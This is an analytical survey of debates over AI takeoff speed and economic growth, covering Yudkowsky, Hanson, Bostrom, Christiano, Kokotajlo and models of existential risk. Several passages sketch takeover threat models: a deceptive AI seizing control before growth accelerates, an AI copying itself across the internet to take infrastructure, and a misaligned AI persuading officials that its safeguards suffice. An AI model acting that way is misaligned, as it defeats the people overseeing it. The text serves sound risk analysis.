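Yudkowsky thought the outcome then depended entirely on the goals of the AI that reached the cliff. An AI that cared nothing for people would take all the resources, because it would gain vastly more that way than from trade. One with good goals could have the same power without killing anyone or telling people how to live. He also thought some kind of world order was desirable in any case, to stop wasteful competition for resources and prevent cruelty to minds running on private computers. If AIs improved too slowly for one to take over,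 he would still want emulated people to set up a constitutional system under majority control.

Hanson separated two problems that the phrase "friendly AI" can cover. "Project friendliness" is about how the winners of a race treat the losers. Rivals can reduce the risk to the losers by merging, sharing information or buying shares in one another. He took the idea of cross-ownership from Imperial, a board game in which the players are bankers who may prefer buying control of a hostile nation to fighting it. "Product friendliness" is about whether the AIs themselves will cooperate or rebel. Developers have good reasons to prevent a rebellion, so Hanson thought the main danger was a few overconfident project leaders. If all leaders took the problem seriously, they would isolate their AIs, test their values and slow down when necessary. He suggested that prediction markets, in which people bet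 on future events, might help produce a credible consensus about the danger.

Yudkowsky said his concern was product friendliness, and that testing wouldn't solve it. He argued that an AI might rewrite itself a billion times, and that its behaviour while weak would be poor evidence of its goals once it was far more capable. He saw friendliness as a mathematical problem that someone had to solve before launch. Hanson asked why observing an AI as it slowly passed through the human level would reveal nothing useful, and why it wouldn't be enough to persuade other developers that the problem was hard. Hanson's precautions can work only if takeoff is slow enough for developers to pause it, in which case their tests can at least reveal some failures.

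In "Shared AI Wins", Hanson applied the same reasoning to competition between developers. Yudkowsky had claimed that AI systems differed so much that trading knowledge between them would be like trading between people who think in different languages. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible forms and then settle on common standards. After that, people who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share. He argued that common standards would also make takeoff safer by keeping projects close together. He warned that most people would treat an announced plan to build an AI that takes over the world as an act of war, however benevolent its developers said it would be. He added that if most AI researchers shared Yudkowsky's fears, governments would probably regulate AI as severely as nuclear weapons, and the need for a heroic project would largely disappear.

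The disagreement about speed led to one about whether AI needed special treatment at all. Yudkowsky joked during the debate that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." Hanson agreed, and concluded that most such booms would be slow and wouldn't require friendliness.

### Returns above and below one

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his 2013 report, Yudkowsky tried to turn the argument into a research question about returns on cognitive reinvestment. To introduce it he used a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron causes the release of k new neutrons on average. The same arithmetic works for an AI. Suppose its first improvement adds 10 units of ability, and each improvement makes possible another one k times as large:

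| Return k | Total gain after 10 improvements | After 50 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | approaches 20 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 99.5 | approaches 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 500 | grows by 10 each time |
| 1.1 | 159 | 11,639 | grows ever faster |

Returns of 0.9 and 1.1 produce fairly similar gains at first, but after fifty improvements the gains differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Someone watching only the early improvements could easily misjudge where the process was heading.

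The time between improvements matters as much as k. In the first reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes, that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. With the same k from the immediate ("prompt") neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, an improvement that requires a new chip factory is like a late neutron, and a change to its own code is like a prompt one. At k = 1.1, the size of the improvements doubles about every seven rounds, which takes seven years if each round takes a year and a week if each takes a day.

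Yudkowsky described three scenarios. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below one because each improvement in performance takes exponentially more work. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 units of work yield a gain equal to their base-10 logarithm, which is 3. If the AI adds those 3 units to the original 1,000, the return rises to only 3.0013, and it hardly changes after that. Machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann might be possible in such a world, but they would cost too much to replace most skilled workers.

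In the "intelligence combustion", a view he attributed roughly to Hanson, k is slightly above one, as it already is for the world economy. Each AI contributes only a tiny part of progress, growth speeds up gradually, and people have some chance to react. In the "intelligence explosion", returns are well above one and improvements come quickly. The first AI to reach this point rewrites its software or acquires far more hardware, and is very capable by the time those easy gains run out.

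The report clarified what the two sides disagreed about but didn't settle the matter. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody understood minds well enough to make the kind of calculation Fermi made when he used his knowledge of uranium atoms to predict that his pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumed curve of returns and say which facts about evolution, computer hardware or chess programs would refute it.

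### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought a similar theory to a much larger audience. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the relevant chapter, gives its central equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise once AI reached human level, first because success would attract money and researchers, and then because the AI would do more of the work itself. He used "crossover" for the point after which the AI contributes most of the effort.

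After crossover, the speed of growth depends on recalcitrance. Suppose the AI supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, and starts at a level of 1. If recalcitrance stays constant at one year, intelligence doubles about every eight months. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the AI gains the same amount each year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, the equation gives infinite intelligence after one year, though real systems would hit physical limits first. These results differ so much that the equation predicts little until someone measures recalcitrance.

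Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low. A project could buy many times more hardware, its AI could read everything on the internet, or researchers could find one last missing insight after everything else was ready. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he didn't exclude a slow one. He linked the length of the takeoff both to people's chance to respond and to the chance that one project gains a decisive strategic advantage:

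| Takeoff | Length | Chance to respond | Decisive strategic advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | minutes to days | almost none, so people must rely on earlier preparations | likely for the first project |
| Moderate | months to years | some, but with little time for study | could go either way |
| Slow | decades to centuries | time for politics, treaties and new institutions | unlikely, because many projects advance together |

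The link comes from comparing the length of takeoff with the leader's head start. A leader with a six-month head start finishes a three-day takeoff long before its nearest rival begins. If takeoff lasts thirty years, the same head start covers less than 2% of the process, and the rival has decades to copy, buy or steal what it lacks. So Bostrom's theory, like the 2008 debate, depends on how fast ideas spread as well as how fast AI improves.

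The reading-group notes question whether more effort would lead to crossover. If Google made its search engine 10% faster and its employees spent 0.5% of their working time searching, the company would save 0.05% of its work. It would need about 1,400 such improvements to double its productivity. To reach crossover, a project would have to produce most of what it uses, and very few organisations come close. AI might be an exception, since AI research consists largely of thinking and programming, but it also needs chips, electricity and data that others supply. Extra money may also achieve less than Bostrom expected. After the 1979 oil crisis, rich countries sharply increased their funding for renewable energy research, but several measures of progress continued along remarkably straight lines.

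The notes and the discussion below them also include an objection to the idea that an AI will find easy gains once it reaches human level. If extra hardware is cheap and useful, developers should already be using it before their AI is as capable as a person. Similarly, an AI that can read the whole internet will probably have read much of it while learning to read. The objection is sound for commercial projects that use whatever works, but weaker for an AI that can suddenly earn or steal resources its makers couldn't afford.

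### Tomasik's case for a soft takeoff

Brian Tomasik wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* mainly out of concern for the suffering AI might cause. He had long leaned towards Yudkowsky's view, partly out of respect for his opinions, but changed his mind in 2014 after a friend argued that scarce computing power would slow AI down and let it spread through society.

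Tomasik argued that, if anything, AIs' intelligence should be exploding now, because their designers are far smarter than they are, and it is normally easier to improve something much less intelligent than yourself than something as intelligent as you are. Once AIs have to improve themselves, they will have no smarter designer to help them and no better example to copy. This is a useful correction to the idea that self-improvement must start an explosion, but it leaves out the number of designers. Human engineers take decades to raise and train, while a company can run as many copies of an AI as its computers can handle.

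He then replied to six of Bostrom's arguments. He found little precedent for a single insight that improved AI by many orders of magnitude, since even neural networks had developed in stages. He doubted that an AI would suddenly gain access to the internet's content by learning to read like a ten-year-old, because a version that read like a six-year-old would already have consumed it. He expected the surges of money and researchers to come before AI reached human level, and guessed that even an arms race would multiply funding by ten or perhaps fifty. He added that the world economy and computer hardware already improved through feedback without exploding.

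Bostrom had also argued that a small project might outpace the rest of the world because most of the world's talent wouldn't be working on that system. Tomasik compared this with IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and took about fifteen people roughly four years to build. They used tools that millions of others had developed, and Watson was a far smaller advance than a takeover would need.

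Tomasik thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was that digital minds could run perhaps 10,000 times faster than people and make copies of themselves. But he expected many groups to have AIs by then, including narrower systems that could help people respond at machine speed. In the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, for example, an automatic circuit breaker stopped a spiral that was moving too fast for human traders.

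A soft takeoff didn't entirely reassure him. He thought an AI of only human ability might be able to seize control of infrastructure by copying itself across the internet. He also expected AI to end up under a single authority in the long run, because a ruler who can reprogram its servants doesn't have to fear rebellion. This weakens the link between slow takeoff and shared power, since competition may last throughout the takeoff and still end in a monopoly.

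Tomasik thought the most useful question for altruists was who would control the outcome. If a few developers would, altruists should try to influence AI experts and perhaps their corporate or military leaders. If AI spread through society, then laws, institutions and people without technical training would also matter a great deal. He generally wanted less funding for AI, so that society would have more time to think.

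### Preparing for the less likely case

People who find a soft takeoff more likely may still have reason to work on hard-takeoff scenarios. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who asked what takeoff speed implies for action today, measured takeoff from the first AI of nearly human ability to the point when AI far exceeds people in almost all areas or does almost all economically productive work. The shorter this period is, the more depends on work done before it begins.

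Suppose that a hard takeoff has a 20% chance and a soft takeoff 80%. A research programme that would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point in a hard takeoff lowers the expected risk by 0.2 points. One that would reduce it by 0.1 points in a soft takeoff lowers the expected risk by only 0.08. With these odds, work on a hard takeoff is the better choice if it would reduce risk in that scenario by more than four times as much as the alternative would in a soft takeoff.

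There are reasons to expect a difference that large. In a soft takeoff, governments and companies can see accidents happen and spend heavily on preventing more, so much of today's work would get done anyway. Tomasik similarly wrote that early thinking about AI policy was worthwhile but not astronomically so, because society would "pick up the slack" as the issue became prominent. In a hard takeoff, a few researchers might do most of the relevant work that ever gets done.

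But neglected work isn't always effective. Researchers who prepare for a hard takeoff have to guess what the decisive system will look like and persuade whoever builds it to use their methods. If nobody can solve alignment in advance, or the leading developer ignores the solution, extra work could have almost no effect.

Forethought discusses the same calculation for timelines, using "leverage" to mean a strategy's expected impact if a given scenario happens. Some think short timelines offer more leverage because they are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover. Forethought counters that longer timelines give people more time to build resources and improve their understanding before the critical period. A slow takeoff may have a similar advantage, because a researcher trained today could train others during the takeoff, and laws passed early could shape many generations of AI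 systems.

The argument from greater influence therefore can't show that everyone should prepare for a hard takeoff, though it does mean that people's choice of work is poor evidence of what they expect to happen.

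## Whether faster economic growth makes advanced AI safer

By 2013 Yudkowsky, once indifferent to economic growth, suspected that it was dangerous. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013), he still thought that growth was good in a world of steady technological progress. But he expected the future to depend on a race between Friendly AI (FAI) and AI without reliably good goals, and he feared that growth favored the latter.

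### Research that more people can speed up

A richer world has more researchers and more computers, and Yudkowsky thought both would speed up unsafe AI more than safety research. He thought developers could cobble unsafe AI together from many separate pieces, so a larger workforce would finish it sooner. Friendly AI needed a theory of how a system can keep its goals while it rewrites itself, and he expected each insight to depend on the one before, so extra researchers would help less. He also thought unsafe AI would probably gain more from computing power.

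Suppose building unsafe AI takes 600,000 researcher-years of work that people can divide freely, while making AI safe takes thirty insights that must come in sequence, each taking a year. With 15,000 AI researchers, unsafe AI arrives after 40 years, ten years after safety research finishes. With 30,000, it arrives after 20 years, when safety research is still ten insights short. Doubling the safety team wouldn't change this, because each insight would still take a year.

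Yudkowsky asked whether a well-meaning person should pass up chances to help growth. He felt inhibited about promoting his own ideas, such as a network of robotic electric cars. He didn't propose slowing the world economy, which he thought would have tiny effects and carry its own risks.

The argument depends entirely on growth affecting the two kinds of research differently. As one reader replied, a slowdown that leaves their proportions unchanged only postpones the outcome. Another thought growth would favor Friendly AI research, the reverse of Yudkowsky's view, because chip research already had so much money that more would add little, while Friendly AI research had so little that extra funding could help a lot. Others expected stagnation to make people less cooperative and more willing to take technological risks to restore growth. Economic output may also be a poor guide to the pace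 of research. A cold war between the United States and China, for example, could slow growth while speeding up work on military technology.

Paul Christiano objected that the argument depended on too many assumptions. He listed five, including that the type of AI people build decides the future, that it will arrive quite soon, and that safety depends mainly on a theory of stable goals. He gave none of them more than an even chance, and all five together less than 1%. He guessed that if all five were true, raising productivity by 1% for a year would make the future 0.002% worse. Given the low odds, he put the expected harm at 0.00002%, and he thought the benefit from a lower risk of war was several orders of magnitude larger.

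Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and ignoring other ways it could happen. He put the odds at 5:1 to 10:1 that the goals of a self-improving AI determine the future, 2:1 to 4:1 that safety research is more serial than other AI research, and at least 10:1 that growth affects AI work. Converting these odds to probabilities and multiplying them gives a chance of roughly 50% to 66% that growth does harm, but doesn't measure how much harm it does.

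Christiano's case for growth was that it speeds up most of what people are trying to do, including education and government, more than it speeds up wars, accidents and ageing. If people reach a given technology in 30 years instead of 40, and the yearly chance of a major war stays the same, they face about a quarter less risk of war in the meantime.

Yudkowsky asked whether his disagreement with Christiano was really about local takeoff, in which one project leaves everyone else behind. Peace and good schools would then matter only if they affected that project, but they would matter much more if many developers and governments shared control. Christiano considered a fast local takeoff unlikely, but thought that even in that case a better-educated society would be more likely to delay a dangerous launch. Yudkowsky answered that faster growth would force that decision sooner, leaving less time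 to think about it. Local takeoff would make the race between safety and capabilities research more important, but it is not evidence that safety research is the more serial of the two.

### Which technologies come first

Christiano was less enthusiastic about growth than this exchange might suggest. In *The value of prosperity* (2013), he considered what would happen if everyone's real income rose by 1%. He thought the main benefit would come from speeding up the things people pay for, but acknowledged that some harms are by-products of productive activity.

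In an essay the following year, he argued that the past benefits of progress are weak evidence of its effect on the distant future. Better technology improves life when it arrives and helps people develop the next technology, but physical limits must eventually stop this progress. If someone had replaced the world of 1800 with that of 1900, people would have enjoyed the nineteenth century much more, but the same later events would have happened a hundred years sooner, and distant descendants would live in much the same world.

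Faster progress could still matter if it helped people survive dangers whose timing doesn't depend on progress, such as asteroids. Christiano put the combined chance of catastrophe from natural disasters and alien contact at under 0.01% a year, so making the same progress a year sooner would improve the odds of survival by less than that. He thought people would create almost all the serious risks themselves, and that faster progress would hasten those risks nearly as much as the means to deal with them. He concluded that the direction of intellectual progress was about ten times as important as its overall speed. He thought faster AI progress would hugely benefit people now alive, but that understanding where AI was heading probably mattered more.

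Nick Bostrom had already named this approach differential technological development. It means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. It concerns the order in which technologies arrive, whereas a growth rate describes how fast they all arrive. A society that can detect new diseases before amateurs can engineer them is safer than one that gains these abilities in the opposite order, even if both societies take twenty years to gain the two.

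This also makes Yudkowsky's inhibition about electric cars look excessive. A person who wants safety research to finish first can usually do much more by funding it than by withholding ideas for transport. But one reader of Christiano's essay objected that people know how to speed up progress and have little experience of steering it. People can also misjudge which technology will protect them. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan, for example, followed the logic of differential development, but it treated superhuman AI as the protection that had to arrive before nanotechnology.

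### Richer societies and spending on safety

The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, later known for his forecasts about AI, make the opposite case to Yudkowsky's in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They study the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss, beginning with "state risk", which depends on existing technology. If a stage of technology carries a 0.1% risk each year, the total risk is 9.5% over a century at that stage and 4.9% over fifty years. Staying there forever would make catastrophe certain eventually. Faster progress reduces the total risk, provided that later stages become safe enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving at all.

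Growing wealth gives a reason to expect safer stages. In the main model, the yearly risk is

δ = k × A^α × x^β.

Here k is a constant and A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume. People consume a share x of that maximum and give up the rest for safety, through spending or regulation. Technology raises risk (α > 0), but β is larger than α, so people can lower risk by holding consumption steady and putting all additional output into safety.

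A planner chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. The result depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. While people are poor, the planner gives up nothing, so risk rises with technology. Once they are rich, extra consumption adds little to their lives and extinction would destroy much more, so the planner spends heavily on safety and risk falls. If γ is above 1, risk falls fast enough to leave some chance of surviving indefinitely.

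In the paper's example, γ is 1.5, technology improves 2% a year, and today's risk is 0.1% a year. Risk peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has roughly a 65% chance of lasting survival. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

With these numbers, the formulas imply that after the peak, yearly risk falls by only 0.4% a year in the long run, so it takes about 173 years to halve. In a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier version, *Existential risk and economic growth*, a reader asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years when people worried about AI usually think the outcome will be decided within 20 to 100 years. Over the first century, faster growth seemed to increase the risk.

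Yudkowsky's case also doesn't fit an assumption of the main model, because he thought safety depended on insights that take time to reach, however rich the world is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner include a similar case, in which technology makes the world more dangerous while protection improves on its own fixed schedule. Speeding up technology in that case can reduce the chance of survival from a positive number to zero. The models show that Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on whether growth also speeds up protection or makes people buy more of it, so they don't refute it.

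The model also covers "transition risk", which comes from developing new technology. If each experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, doing experiments faster doesn't change the total risk, but if running several at once makes each more dangerous, it raises the total. Speed is more likely to reduce risk under sensible policy, partly because the model assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments. This is true of wastewater monitoring but not of protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy. AI poses both kinds of risk, since a developer can lose control of a system while training it or years after releasing it.

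The largest omission is competition. In the same forum discussion, Carl Shulman argued that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology regardless of how much they consume. A rich country may want safety more than a poor one and still race, because stopping alone wouldn't make it safe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises a problem specific to AI, which is that the extra safety spending may never happen if an AI's values become fixed before people recognise the danger.

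Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that policy failures can overturn their result, and they don't oppose regulation. They favour safety measures that target a particular risk without slowing general progress much, which is close to differential development. In the abstract of the 2025 version, they state their main claim more cautiously, saying that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

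### Growth against a yearly chance of extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applied the trade-off to AI directly. In the basic case of Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, society decides how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow quickly but might kill everyone. Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly chance of extinction, and T the number of years before society stops. With today's consumption set at 1, society maximises

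e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT)),

the chance of surviving multiplied by the utility of the consumption it reaches. The best time to stop is when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, which makes them less willing to gamble.

Suppose AI brings 10% growth with a 1% yearly risk, and a year of life is now worth six years' consumption. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of about five for the United States in 2019.) Society should stop when that value reaches 10:

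| Curvature γ | Years of AI growth | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

When γ is 1, utility is 6 + ln(c), so every doubling of consumption adds the same utility, and society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so society soon has little left to gain. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, and society shouldn't run the AI at all in any of the three cases.

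Longer lives can justify a higher risk of extinction than extra consumption can, because an extra year of life doesn't lose value as quickly. Suppose society faces a single gamble, with γ = 2. Even unlimited consumption would raise yearly utility only from 6 to 7, which justifies at most a 14% chance of extinction. Now suppose that AI leaves consumption unchanged but halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. If people discount the future by another 1% a year, the present value of a remaining life rises from 1/0.02 = 50 years to 1/0.015 = 67 years, which justifies at most a 25% chance of extinction.

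This last calculation counts only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept far less risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. The basic case also has a single decision-maker who knows the risk and can stop at any time, and stopping carries no risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this last assumption the main fault of such models, since some dangerous technologies already exist. Society in the basic case also has no way to make the AI safer, so the only benefit of waiting is avoiding the gamble.

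*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) presents a later model in which society can spend money on safety. It starts from the value people place on avoiding death, which implies paying about $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of dying. If the danger is spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of national output each year, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight.

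### Whether extra time buys safety

Whether delay is useful also depends on how productive safety spending is. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. His scenario uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as a limit of roughly 1% a month allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the developer will accept up to 12 months of delay before it fears a rival too much to wait, which sets a deadline of 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no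 policy can meet both the safety limit and the deadline.

Nobody has measured that productivity, so the 57% mainly shows how much the case for delay depends on it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) raises another uncertainty. People learn about some dangers just by waiting but discover others only by scaling up the technology, and delay helps only with the first kind.

Gan's model also gives a reason to prefer delaying AI to slowing the whole economy. Computing power quadruples each year in his scenario, even while capability research is paused. A developer that starts a year late can therefore follow its original path with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the difference for safety. A general slowdown would lose much of this advantage, because the supply of computers would grow more slowly.

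## Christiano's slow takeoff and the dispute over measuring it by output

Christiano told Yudkowsky in 2013 that he considered a fast local takeoff unlikely. He set out his reasons in a February 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds", which defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. In a fast takeoff, growth might go from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of growth near 30%. Christiano chose output because he thought it a good indicator of AI's other effects, including any large military advantage.

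### Why weaker AI should come first

Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so if many developers are trying to build extremely powerful AI, one of them will build somewhat weaker AI first, and it will be almost as useful. He therefore expected AI that could raise growth to 50% a year to arrive before AI that could raise it to 100%, and thought the gap would probably be years, not months or decades.

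Developers have a financial reason to build weaker AI first. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier a rival could have raised half as much to train one that would only transform it, and earned enormous profits for those six months. The most powerful system therefore arrives in a world that weaker ones have already changed.

Christiano thought the history of technology mostly fits this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He considered the best argument against his view to be the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, which Yudkowsky had used in 2008. If the slightly worse AI is like a chimpanzee, it will be nearly useless and have no noticeable effect on the economy. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will select AI for it at every stage. In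 *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) compared evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales jump when it finally hires salespeople, but a company that cared about profit would have hired them years earlier.

This answer explains why the gap between chimpanzees and humans need not recur, but it doesn't show that a half-useful AI must exist. If general usefulness depends on something nobody yet knows how to build, paying developers to look for it doesn't guarantee they'll find a weaker version first.

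A "slow" takeoff has a longer build-up, so for a given date of superintelligence it brings disruption sooner. If superintelligence arrives in 2040, 2037 could look ordinary in a fast takeoff, while in a slow one output might already be growing by 20% a year. Yudkowsky later objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so they may also expect the disruption to start later. He was right about that, but Christiano's point still holds for anyone planning for the last few years before superintelligence.

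Christiano drew mixed lessons for safety. In a slow takeoff, it becomes obvious that AI will transform the world well before it can kill everyone, so researchers have some time to try different approaches and policymakers have some time to respond. But this happens within a few years, while everything else is changing too, so people could easily fail unless they prepare in advance. Their plans also have to suit a world already in turmoil, rather than the world of 2018 with one laboratory about to win.

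A reader of the essay pointed out that a slow takeoff could be more dangerous in one respect, because the first safe AI may have to compete with AIs whose makers gave up safety for capability, whereas in a fast takeoff it would face only humans. Christiano agreed that neither case is strictly easier. He distrusted collections of plans that each work in a single simple scenario, and had more hope for a plan that works in several.

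### A takeoff on the boundary

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually for years yet have no major effect on the economy until shortly before transforming it. Christiano replied with a simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year.

Suppose human output stays at 100. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output starts that year at 100, because the total then goes from 100 + 100 = 200 to 100 + 300 = 400. The preceding years look like this:

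| Years before the doubling starts | AI output | Total output | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 7.1% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 20% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 50% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 100% |

Total output rises 98%, from 101.2 to 200, over the four years before the doubling, so the case narrowly misses counting as a slow takeoff. If human output also grows by 3% a year, total output rises 2.2-fold over those four years and the takeoff counts as slow. The result also depends heavily on how fast AI output grows. With human output fixed, total output nearly triples in the four years before its first one-year doubling if AI output multiplies by 2.5 each year, but rises by only half if AI output quadruples each year.

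Either way, people who watch only total output get little warning. Growth in the first of the four years is 2.4%, which would not stand out. Growth of 7% the next year could pass for a strong boom. By the time statisticians can report a year of 20% growth, less than a year remains before output starts to double annually. AI output gives a much earlier signal because it has been tripling every year. Eight years before the doubling, it is only about 0.015% of the total, but anyone who measures it separately can see the trend.

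In the same reply, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Almost all of that probability was for worlds close to the boundary between slow and fast, and he gave less than 10% to AI that jumps straight to overwhelming power. He thought real takeoffs would probably be slower than the simple sum implies. Humans and AIs are likely to produce more together than separately, for example while AI can do short tasks but not long projects. New computers and large experiments also take time, however much AI labour is available, and investment in AI may be growing more slowly by then.

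Christiano also saw reasons to expect a faster takeoff. Only a small minority of people work on AI research, so if half of all AI labour goes into it, progress could speed up when AI does the work of millions of people, long before it does the work of billions. He concluded that the same takeoff could count as fast or slow depending on how one values AI research relative to other intellectual work. Near the boundary between fast and slow, the label gives very little information about how dangerous the situation is.

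### The precedent of farming

Christiano meant a fast takeoff to be faster than anything in economic history. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* checked this by looking for times when output doubled in n years without ever having doubled before in 4n years, and found two. Output doubled between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, although it had never previously doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, and probably hadn't doubled in any earlier period of 24,000 years. The centuries after 1300 came close but don't count because of an earlier doubling.

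The Industrial Revolution isn't on the list, so by this test it was a slow takeoff. Hanson's growth curves also show farming arriving abruptly and industry gradually, but this is weak support because the list and the curves both rest mostly on De Long's shaky estimates. Christiano conceded that he had been wrong about the precedents, though he suspected that better data would make those early accelerations look less abrupt. A fast takeoff would then resemble the arrival of farming, sped up a thousandfold or more.

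### Losing control before growth accelerates

Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author of the AI Impacts page, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that the test measured the wrong thing. He thought people who worry about AI should care most about the point of no return, when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risk. Advances in AI would cause both this loss and faster growth, but they might be different advances that take effect after different delays, so he saw no reason to expect the two at the same time.

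Faster growth probably requires AI that is cheaper than human workers, along with new products, robots and factories. Taking power may require much less. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run can't replace ordinary workers, but it could be the power behind a political faction. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, less time than many products need to take over a market. A badly aligned AI might only have to persuade officials that its safeguards are adequate, which many respected people are already telling them. Rival powers might also keep their best AI off the market, or AI-written persuasion might damage public reasoning so badly that people can no longer govern the technology.

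Kokotajlo added that if the important skills all arrive together, AI will probably take off so suddenly that output is irrelevant. If they arrive separately, he argued, the skills that change who holds power could come years before or after the ones that raise growth.

Kokotajlo cited European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't speed up much until about 1850. Christiano had once described slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years between European dominance and rapid growth would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years. Kokotajlo warned against relying on the analogy, and the colonial powers had centuries to build up their advantage. Still, it shows that the balance of power can shift decisively while total output looks normal.

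Kokotajlo proposed to call a takeoff slow to the extent that it meets five conditions in the period before the point of no return:

- Smaller alignment failures happen before catastrophic ones.
- The most important AIs differ from one another, and are not copies of one model.
- Many people are alarmed about the risk.
- Many projects share in the progress.
- The world has already become strange, with a lot of important things happening fast.

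He gave two scenarios in which this definition and the output test give different results. In one, firms take years to deploy new AI widely. There are plenty of warnings and competing projects, and everyone is alarmed, but a deceptive AI gains control before the economy speeds up. Growth then jumps from 3% to 300%. In the other, a government requisitions the country's largest computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents, but it is so expensive and so heavily restricted that output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. By the output test, the first takeoff is fast and the second is slow, although people get far more warning in the first.

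In a later review of his own post, Kokotajlo reported that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, partly because AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so firms could deploy them and speed up the economy before much better versions existed. This is a good answer to the argument from slow deployment, unless developers keep their best systems to themselves. Kokotajlo's definition also has the drawback that two people could disagree about whether the same world was alarmed or strange enough to meet it, whereas they could settle a bet about output.

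### The argument over smooth progress

Yudkowsky rejected economic growth as a measure in 1998 and again in September 2021, when he went through "Takeoff speeds" section by section in an online chat. He and Christiano then argued about it directly. Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until, one day, everyone died within seconds. MIRI, which published the transcripts, presents the dispute as partly about existing technology. Christiano thought developers essentially had the technology for AGI already, in systems such as GPT-3, and could steadily scale it up over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that it would probably take people by surprise.

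Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth until the end because he thought regulation and bureaucracy held the economy back, rather than a shortage of good ideas. He argued that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly get the vaccine to patients sooner. Similarly, an AI able to build houses wouldn't help where building them is illegal. On this view, AI can transform the economy only once it is powerful enough to overcome such barriers, and an AI that powerful could also kill everyone.

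Christiano answered that AI could improve factories, robots, solar panels, semiconductors and mining equipment, and that the whole world was unlikely to refuse. But he granted that a hard takeoff was very likely if people first declined to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and later changed their minds. Rules that hold back only the use of weak systems could therefore make the eventual change more abrupt.

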